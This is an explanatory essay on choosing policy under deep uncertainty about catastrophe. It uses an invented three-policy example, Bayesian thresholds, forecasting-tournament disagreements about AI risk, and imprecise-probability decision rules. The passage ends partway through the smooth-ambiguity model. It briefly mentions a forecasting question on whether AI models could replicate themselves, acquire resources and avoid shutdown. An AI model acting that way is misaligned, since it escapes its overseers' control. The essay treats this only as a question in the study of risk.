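# Planning policy under deep uncertainty about catastrophic risk

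## What deep uncertainty is, and an example to reason with

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose when nobody can establish how likely the possible outcomes are, or when the people involved cannot agree on how likely they are. Planning against catastrophe is one of the harder cases, because a government that builds a sea wall, stockpiles vaccines or restricts a technology has to act before anyone can tell whether the danger is real. Some informed people may think the danger will never arrive. If they are right, the public could have spent the money on something else. But if the government listens to them and they are wrong, the loss may be irreversible. Further study sometimes settles the question in time, but the choice is difficult when the government must decide while experts still disagree.

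### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Much of the later vocabulary goes back to this distinction. A champagne maker faces a risk in this sense. No one can say which bottles will burst, but the proportion stays nearly constant, so the maker treats breakage as a cost like labour or materials. The size of the proportion hardly matters. Similarly, a fire insurer pools thousands of buildings, so the owner of a single building pays a steady premium instead of facing an unpredictable loss.

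Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the probabilities for a fair die, but they have to count past cases to find the probability of a house fire. In many practical decisions neither method works, and people have to rely on what Knight called an estimate. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory, for example, has no long run of identical factories to tabulate. The manufacturer will still form an opinion about the chance of success, and probably a second opinion about how far to trust the first, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a figure as an objective probability. The boundary between counting and estimating is a matter of degree, since no case is wholly unique and people can always form a class of similar cases if they define similarity loosely enough.

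People don't make this distinction in everyday speech, and "catastrophic risk" usually covers both kinds of threat, including many that nobody can reliably quantify.

### Randomness and ignorance

People can also be uncertain for two different reasons: chance and ignorance. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may know the rate of false alarms very well, but whether one will occur today is still a matter of chance, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. If the engineers have not yet measured the rate, they also face epistemic uncertainty, the specialist term for ignorance, which testing can reduce.

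Research does not always reduce ignorance. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, point out that new knowledge about a complex process can reveal uncertainties that nobody had noticed before. The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty also depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

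Uncertainty about whether a new kind of threat is real is mostly ignorance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe pure ignorance as concerning a single case that is either true or false, and as naturally measured by a person's confidence in what they know. A 5% probability that some technology can cause a disaster expresses that kind of confidence. It does not mean that the technology causes a disaster in one world out of twenty.

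### How deep the uncertainty goes

Walker and colleagues also graded uncertainty by its severity, on a scale that runs from complete knowledge to total ignorance. The steps between the two extremes had names in the 2003 paper. In a later version, Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, numbers them:

- Level 1: a person admits to not being certain but does not measure the uncertainty. The usual treatment is to change a model's inputs slightly and see whether the answer moves.
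- Level 2: statistics describe the uncertainty adequately, as when a forecast comes with a margin of error. Knight's "risk" sits here.
- Level 3: analysts can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them.
- Level 4: analysts know only that they do not know.

Other accounts split the last level into Level 4a, where analysts can still put some bounds around many plausible futures, and Level 4b, where they cannot and have to expect surprises they are unable to describe in advance.

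Walker equates deep uncertainty with Level 4, but the definition Walker quotes is somewhat wider. It comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study by the American research institute RAND of choices whose effects last for decades. Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the system works, what probabilities to give its uncertain quantities, and how to value the outcomes. For a coastal city at risk of flooding, the three questions are how warming changes storms, how likely a surge of a given height is, and how to weigh a flooded neighbourhood against forty years of higher taxes.

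Because Lempert and colleagues' definition includes the words "cannot agree", disagreement alone can make a committee's uncertainty deep. Suppose each member holds a precise probability and can defend it, but no two of the figures match. No member is at Level 4, since each claims to know something definite, yet the committee as a whole has no probability to act on.

### Priors, updating and expected loss

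Someone who cannot measure a probability may still have to act. Knight imagined an urn of red and black balls. One person knows only that it contains both colours, and another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If the first person has to bet, they can only treat the two colours as equally likely, whatever the true proportion is. Knight conceded that, for a single decision considered on its own, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act. They express their opinion as a probability and act on it.

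The probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence is that person's prior. Bayesian updating, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the rule for revising a prior when the evidence comes in. Everything turns on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, a number that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

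odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an urn holds four balls, either three red and one black or one red and three black. One observer thinks the two possibilities equally likely. A second observer has heard that mostly red urns are very rare, and gives that possibility 1%. Someone draws a ball and it is red. A red ball has a probability of 3/4 if the urn is mostly red and 1/4 if it is mostly black, so the likelihood ratio is 3, and both observers should triple their odds that the urn is mostly red. The first observer's probability rises from 50% to 75%, and the second's from 1% to just under 3%.

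Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same ball, but their estimates still differ widely. Repeated draws bring them closer. If the person drawing puts the ball back each time and red comes up five times in a row, each observer's odds grow by a factor of 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The first observer is now almost certain, and even the second has reached about 71%.

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A house worth $300,000 with a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year carries an expected loss of $600. The owner will lose either nothing or $300,000, but an insurer with many thousands of such houses will pay out about $600 per house, because close to 1 in 500 of them will burn down.

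### Why catastrophes are a special case

Losses from fires average out because there are so many fires. Catastrophes that strike a whole society are much rarer, and planners dealing with them lack most of what makes ordinary risks manageable.

One thing missing is precedent. Measuring a frequency requires a group of similar cases, and Knight explained unmeasurable uncertainty by saying that the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. This problem is worse for some catastrophes than for others. Many rivers have long flood records, and pandemics have recurred often enough to support at least a rough guess, but a disaster caused by a technology that did not exist ten years ago has no record at all. Even a long record is reliable only if conditions have stayed the same, and climate change puts that in doubt for floods.

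The losses may also be permanent. A champagne maker who underestimates breakage loses some money and uses a better figure next year. Knight thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a gamble entirely on its own, since gains and losses on similar gambles tend to offset each other over a lifetime. He allowed one exception, a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A person who is ruined has no later gambles to make up for the loss, and neither does a country that loses most of its population or a species that dies out.

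Finally, societies have little chance to learn by trial. In the urn example, five red balls in a row convinced an observer who began at 1%, but no society can go through five catastrophes to test whether a threat is real. It must rely on near misses, smaller accidents and models, and people who disagree about the threat will often disagree about the likelihood ratio of that evidence too.

Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about whether a threat is real. Suppose that a threat, if real, has a 1% chance of striking in any year. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% if the threat is real and 100% if it is not. Someone who initially thought the threat was 20% likely to be real should lower that estimate only to about 18%.

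### Three policies and two groups of people

Ways of choosing are easier to compare when applied to the same example. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the table decision theorists usually start with. It has a row for each available action, a column for each way the world might be, and the consequence in each cell. In roulette, the rows are the possible bets and the columns are the slots where the ball can land.

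Suppose a government faces a possible threat, which is either real or not, and can choose among three policies called Wait, Prepare and Restrict. Wait costs nothing. Prepare costs 10 and might consist of monitoring, stockpiles and emergency plans. Restrict costs 300, perhaps because it halts a profitable activity that could cause the harm. The catastrophe would cost 1,000. These numbers and the probabilities of catastrophe under each policy are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

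If the threat is not real, the catastrophe never occurs and the government loses only what it spent. If the threat is real, the probability of catastrophe is 1 under Wait, 0.4 under Prepare and 0.05 under Restrict. The expected loss when the threat is real is 1,000 times the probability of catastrophe, plus the cost of the policy. This gives 400 + 10 = 410 for Prepare and 50 + 300 = 350 for Restrict.

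| Policy | Cost of the policy | Probability of catastrophe if the threat is real | Expected loss if the threat is real | Loss if the threat is not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Prepare | 10 | 0.4 | 410 | 10 |
| Restrict | 300 | 0.05 | 350 | 300 |

Wait has the largest loss in one column and the smallest in the other. Restrict has the reverse, and Prepare lies between them in both. The 410 is an average, like the $600 for the house. A government that prepares against a real threat will lose either 10 or 1,010.

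The example is much simpler than any real case. It assumes that everyone agrees on how well each policy works, and that deaths, money and lost freedom can be measured on a single scale. These assumptions leave only one of the three disagreements in the definition by Lempert and colleagues, the one about probability.

Using just two states of the world is also a simplification, though analysts sometimes choose it on purpose. Helgeson discusses a stylised study of Boston's water supply in which the analysts asked what combinations of rainfall and temperature would push the existing reservoirs below a 95% chance of meeting demand in a given year. In Helgeson's version, this boundary divides all possible climates into "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Forecasters need to know much less to use this division than to make a detailed climate projection, but it puts a slight shortage and a ruinous drought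 in the same column. The column "The threat is real" similarly combines catastrophes of many sizes into a single loss of 1,000.

Two groups look at the table. The doubters think there is a 0.12% probability, or about 1 in 830, that the threat is real, while the worried group thinks the probability is 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these figures in 2024 as the forecasts of two groups who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The example uses them as priors about a different, imaginary threat.

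The doubters and the worried accept every number in the table and differ only in how probable they think each column is. Ordinary evidence will not quickly close that gap. Suppose both groups learn something that is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not, which makes it as informative as one red ball from the urn. The worried should raise their probability that the threat is real from 20% to about 43%, and the doubters should raise theirs from 0.12% to about 0.36%. The worried would need two such findings, each independent of the other, to think the threat more likely real than not, while the doubters would need seven.

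## How a prior decides which policy looks reasonable

If p is the probability that the threat in the worked example is real, the expected loss of Prepare is 410p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 400p. The same calculation gives 1,000p for Wait and 300 + 50p for Restrict.

| Policy | Expected loss | For the doubters (p = 0.12%) | For the worried (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000p | 1.2 | 200 |
| Prepare | 10 + 400p | 10.5 | 90 |
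| Restrict | 300 + 50p | 300.1 | 310 |

The doubters should wait and the worried should prepare, although they agree on every cost.

### Threshold probabilities

The best choice changes at the threshold probabilities, where two policies have equal expected loss. For Wait and Prepare, 1,000p = 10 + 400p gives p = 1/60, or 1.67%. For Prepare and Restrict, 10 + 400p = 300 + 50p gives p = 82.9%. Wait is best below 1.67%, Restrict is best above 82.9%, and Prepare is best in between.

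A disagreement about probability matters for policy only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold where the best policy changes. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 60% should both choose Prepare. Without Prepare, the doubters and the worried would also agree, this time on Wait, because it beats Restrict whenever p is below 31.6%.

So the two groups disagree about whether Prepare is worth its price. If the threat is real, Prepare lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1 to 0.4 and saves 600 on average. Before anyone knows whether the threat is real, the expected saving is 600p, which is 0.72 for the doubters and 120 for the worried. At a price of 10, the government is paying about fourteen times what Prepare is worth by the doubters' estimate, but only a twelfth of what it is worth by the worried group's.

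Some people who reject a precaution may not think the catastrophe is improbable. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that other philosophers' dismissals of AI risk are usually ambiguous. They may think the risk is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Asking them for a probability would help clarify which they mean.

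### Doing nothing implies a probability

Wait has the lowest expected loss only if p is below 1.67%. Suppose an official accepts the table but argues that the government should do nothing because nobody knows whether the threat is real. That official is acting like someone who is more than 98% sure that there is no threat. Choosing Prepare implies much less about p, since Prepare has the lowest expected loss for any p from 1.67% to 82.9%.

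In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger says that decision-makers constantly rely on forecasts without stating them. His examples include congressional hearings on AI, where the unstated assumption was that the risk is large enough to matter.

The official could reply that waiting may allow time for research, a benefit the table leaves out. The official might also refuse to give a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supports methods other than ordinary probability where ignorance is the main problem. But an official with a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing a policy, and "do nothing" does not follow from the range alone.

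### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The choice of prior was central to a 2023 dispute about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology like AI, just as no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He answers predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than all the ways a society might adapt. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

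Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared). The fallacy is to reason that a situation is completely uncertain, and that it will therefore be fine. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, tried to find a better argument that Cowen might have meant. He came up with three candidates and rejected them all:

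- *Nothing has killed humanity before, so without strong evidence the estimate should stay very low.* Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. There is no record of similar cases to consult, and that would hardly be a reason to relax.
- *Extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%.* Anyone can shrink this figure by thinking of more futures, and there is no reason to suppose they are all equally likely.
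- *A danger counts as zero until someone proves it.* Alexander recalls doctors who told the public early on that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies.

Alexander's own rule is that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, and that anyone who prefers another number has to argue for it. In the worked example, 50% leads to Prepare. But like counting futures, this rule gives answers that depend on how people divide up the possibilities. If "the threat is real" is split into two cases, accident and misuse, and every case is given equal probability, the chance that the threat is real rises to 67%. If "the threat is not real" is split into sixty cases instead, that chance falls to 1 in 61, just below the threshold for Wait. People still need a reason to divide the possibilities one way rather than another.

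Much of Cowen's case doesn't depend on a low p, though, and Alexander does not quote this part. Cowen thinks that the long period of calm and slow technological change in America is ending anyway, so no available policy would preserve it. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that a pause could give China the lead, and that international cooperation is not realistic. In the table's terms, he is saying that the loss from adopting Restrict is far more than 300, or that Restrict does far less to prevent catastrophe. Cowen also supports and has funded some work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which is closer to Prepare than to Wait. With the example's numbers, Prepare is the best policy even at Alexander's 33%, with an expected loss of 142 against 316.5 for Restrict, so opposing Prepare requires a low p but opposing Restrict doesn't.

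Cowen's argument is weakest where it moves from "every specific scenario is unlikely" to not worrying much about the total. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe with a 1% chance each add up to a 20% chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* also made the good point that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can say what nuclear power will do to society in the long run.

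Cowen still holds that people worried about AI risk must make a more convincing case. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thinks they are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain. That objection concerns what a government may impose on people as well as how probable the risk is.

### How much evidence would change the policy

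The doubters' odds that the threat is real are about 1 to 832, and Prepare becomes the better policy when the odds rise above 1 to 59. The doubters should therefore switch to Prepare if they see evidence more than about 14 times (832/59) as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. The worried start at odds of 1 to 4, so they should switch to Wait only if they see evidence nearly 15 times (59/4) as likely if the threat is not real as if it is.

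Neither figure is hopelessly large. Three independent findings, each as informative as a red ball from the urn, have a combined likelihood ratio of 27. That would raise the doubters' probability of a threat to about 3%, and they should then prepare, even though they would still think a threat very unlikely.

The same three findings would raise the worried group's estimate to 87%, above the threshold for Restrict. Both groups would then have changed their policy, but they would still disagree. For both to favour Prepare at the same time, the combined likelihood ratio must be between about 14 and 19. More evidence may not end a policy dispute, because shared evidence moves both sides in the same direction.

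Reassuring evidence can accumulate slowly. If a real threat has a 1% chance of striking each year, people who start out worried would need about 268 quiet years before Wait became their best policy.

The doubters should also not expect to change their minds, because a person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If the doubters thought they had more than about a 7% chance of ending up above 1.67%, their present probability would already have to be higher than 0.12%.

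### Why talking does not always bring priors together

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who reason correctly must converge just by comparing opinions. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the theorem, rational Bayesian agents with identical priors will have identical posteriors (their probabilities after seeing the evidence) if those posteriors and their own rationality are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

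In the earlier urn example, suppose two observers both start at 50% that the urn is mostly red. Each privately draws a ball and puts it back. One sees red and moves to 75%, and the other sees black and moves to 25%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw. The two draws cancel, and both return to 50%.

Now suppose that the observer who drew black had started at 1%, and that both know this. They announce 75% and about 0.3%. Each can again work out what the other saw, the draws cancel, and they return to 50% and 1%. They have the same evidence and still disagree. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only covers people who start with the same prior.

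*The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge can be hard in practice. Still, the theorem implies that if two people keep disagreeing after a full exchange of views, they started from different priors, at least one of them is not reasoning as the theorem requires, or they don't trust each other's stated opinions.

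### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) about threats to humanity, including AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

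Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly, so the institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in December 2025. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

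The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because they said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

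Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments much as the other group did. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such a stalemate is. But people in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported updating their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

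The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

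None of the 37 questions had an answer that would take the median sceptic's forecast above 1.5% or the median concerned participant's below 2%. So no single answer would have moved either group across the worked example's invented threshold of 1.67%.

Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If leading alignment researchers had changed theirs, it would have mattered a lot to the concerned group but not to the median sceptic. This makes it harder to rely on Aumann's theorem in practice, because comparing opinions only helps people who treat each other's opinions as evidence.

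The groups were much closer on longer timescales. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Someone who expects the danger in four centuries has good reason to leave preparations to later generations.

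A few sceptics didn't think the gap should affect policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance. This person's threshold for acting must be below 1%, so both forecasts lead to the same choice.

### Forecasts and surveys since 2023

These forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Both sides had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

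That result favours the specialists by a factor of nearly four on who predicts AI progress better, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so the record so far gives little reason to adopt one side's prior over the other's.

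Most of the questions in the 2023 study resolve in 2030, but progress in AI does not always bear on the disagreement. For example, participants forecast whether AI would by then be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group expected to learn much from it. If AI did solve one, the median sceptic forecast a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe and the median concerned participant 20%, the same as the two groups' forecasts at the end of the study.

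More recent surveys also ask about smaller disasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

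Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher probabilities over a much shorter period. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, saw one another's reasoning and could then revise. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

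Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, or $100 billion of financial loss, as catastrophic. Both are far less than the death of a tenth of humanity, so this should not be read as a sudden rise in alarm. The researchers also describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. A planner has to take p and the size of the loss from the same definition of catastrophe. Combining the 21.5% from the Delphi study with the loss from human extinction would enormously overstate the expected loss.

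### Base rates and many-step arguments

If evidence and discussion don't explain why one person starts at 0.12% and another at 20%, the way people arrive at such numbers might. One way is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, but it's hard to decide which cases to count. Alexander points out that someone could list a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity. Someone else could list about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose, and say that each time it wiped out its predecessor. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

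The choice of past cases can decide the policy by itself. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates an event's probability from a short record by adding two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. If none of 100 inventions caused a catastrophe, the estimate is 1 in 102, or just under 1%. If twelve out of twelve cases ended in extinction, it is 13 in 14, or about 93%. In the worked example, the first estimate leads to Wait and the second to Restrict.

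The same problem comes up with time. A reader of *The basic argument for AI safety*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that superintelligent AI could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any one decade is very small. This is right only if the present decade is like the others, and people worried about AI deny that it is.

People can also build a prior from a chain of steps. Several of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues reasoned that extinction requires many things to go wrong one after another. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 3%, and the best policy in the example is Prepare. If each step has a 40% chance, the probability is 1%, and the best policy is Wait. Few people could say with confidence whether a step in such an argument has a 40% or a 50% chance.

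Many concerned participants reversed the chain and asked what has to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 59% and the chance of catastrophe is 41%. Both calculations are valid, but they differ in which outcome needs a special explanation, and this was the underlying disagreement between the groups. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought less intelligent species usually do badly when a more intelligent one arrives.

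Readers argued about this when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested that the concerned group may make long arguments out of necessity rather than preference, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group much, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair reason to lower p, but a weaker reason to lower it to 0.12%, since even if such arguments are wrong nineteen times out of twenty, each still has a 5% chance of being right.

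Choosing a policy takes more than a good base rate. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a security guard in a building that burglars almost never rob. Every noise the guard has checked has been the wind, and a guard who always assumes it's the wind will almost always be right. But whether the guard should get up and look also depends on how much a burglar could take and how far it is to the door.

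## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

An official who cannot defend any single probability may still be able to defend a range. In the worked example, someone who finds both the doubters and the worried group reasonable might say only that the probability of a real threat is between 0.12% and 20%. Many decision theorists object that a rational person should always be able to settle on one number, however rough. The best-known argument against this view uses an example about drawing balls from an urn.

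### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one marble and can win $90 by betting either that it is red or that it is blue. Many people bet on red. The player then gets a second choice, between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on blue or yellow. Many of the people who bet on red now bet on blue or yellow.

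No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who would rather bet on red than on blue must think red more likely. But yellow wins in both of the later bets, so someone who prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think blue more likely than red. These players prefer bets whose odds they know. Red wins one time in three and "blue or yellow" wins two times in three, while the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

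The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the example, and his paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. Many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates, without expecting the worst. Economists now call this ambiguity aversion. It conflicts with the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which imply that a rational person acts on one set of probabilities. Some leading theorists of the day, including Savage, violated the axioms when Ellsberg gave them the choices.

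Scott Alexander's rule is that total uncertainty means a probability of 50%. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses and nobody has ever tossed the other. Under the rule, heads has a probability of 50% for both coins, so a person should be equally happy to bet on either, but many people prefer the tested coin.

Defenders of single numbers can point out that new evidence changes the estimates for the two coins by different amounts. By Laplace's rule, seeing one head raises the estimate for the untested coin from 50% to 67%, but for the tested coin only from 50% to 50.5%. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that this difference doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin today.

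The preference might still be a mistake. One suggestion is that people have learned to distrust anyone who offers them a bet on an urn with unknown contents, since that person may know what is inside. Flood risk involves no such opponent, so if this is the whole explanation, flood planners have no reason to adopt the preference. Some experiments have also found it to be less common than theorists had assumed. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, expect no conclusive argument on either side and think that reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

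### What a range represents

An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities that a person uses when the evidence does not support a single number. Philosophers often picture it as a committee in one person's head. Each member starts with one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. The official's committee has a member for every number from 0.12% to 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that range to between 0.36% and 43%.

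The range reflects how little the evidence settles. The threat is either real or not, and the official does not have to think that the range contains a true probability. The philosopher Adam Elga, who opposes imprecise probabilities, gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It's hard to see why anyone should be exactly 18%, 54% or 91% confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

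In climate science, for example, Heal and Millner show twenty published estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Each estimate is a probability distribution. Most put much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C, but they give very different probabilities of much greater warming. Analysts can't simply treat the twenty as independent measurements and average them, because the underlying climate models share data and assumptions in ways that nobody can quantify.

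A range of probabilities also allows someone to be undecided between two policies without thinking them equally good. A person with a single probability who has no preference between the policies must think them exactly equal, so any small discount on one should make them prefer it. But cutting the price of Prepare from 10 to 9 would not end the disagreement in the official's committee about Wait and Prepare, because it would only lower the threshold from 1.67% to 1.5%.

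### How to choose with a range

Each policy in the worked example now has a range of expected losses.

| Policy | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss | Where in the range it is the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.2 | 200 | Below 1.67% |
| Prepare | 10.5 | 90 | Above 1.67% |
| Restrict | 300.1 | 310 | Nowhere |

The official can already rule out Restrict, since even its smallest expected loss is greater than the largest under either of the other policies. Theorists have proposed several ways to deal with the remaining disagreement about Wait and Prepare.

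**Maxmin expected utility.** The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published this rule in 1989. The official finds the largest expected loss for each policy and chooses the policy with the smallest. These losses are 200, 90 and 310, so the official prepares. Unlike plain maximin, the rule takes probabilities into account. It also explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn. People bet on red rather than blue because the lowest expected winnings are $30 for red and nothing for blue. They bet on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" because the lowest expected winnings are $60 for the first and $30 for the second.

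The rule follows from a weaker version of the usual axiom that if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option must not reverse the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, require this only if the third option pays the same whatever happens, because an option whose payoff varies can work as a hedge. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide between betting on blue and betting on yellow has exactly a one in three chance of winning, however many of the marbles are blue.

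The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a less demanding rule, **E-admissibility**, which permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. Within the range, Wait is best below 1.67% and Prepare is best above it, so the official may choose either but not Restrict. Levi allowed further considerations to narrow the choice, and an official who then picked the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss would choose Prepare.

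The statistician Peter Walley favoured a rule under which people reject an option only if a single other option beats it at every probability in the range. Bradley, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, describes this rule as more permissive than Levi's. The two rules give the same answer here, because Wait beats Restrict throughout the range.

**Smooth ambiguity.** Maxmin expected utility gives no extra credit to the more plausible parts of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let people weight them. The value of a policy f is

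V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [ u(f) ] ) ]

and the official chooses the policy with the highest value. The formula works from the inside out:

- u(f) is the utility of each possible result of the policy. In the worked example it is simply the loss with a minus sign.
- π is one of the probability distributions in the range, and E_π averages the utilities using it. This gives the expected utility of the policy if π is right.
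- φ is an increasing function that expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If it is a straight line, the person is neutral. If it bends so that bad averages count for disproportionately more, the person is averse to ambiguity.
- μ gives each π a weight, and E_μ averages the results using those weights.

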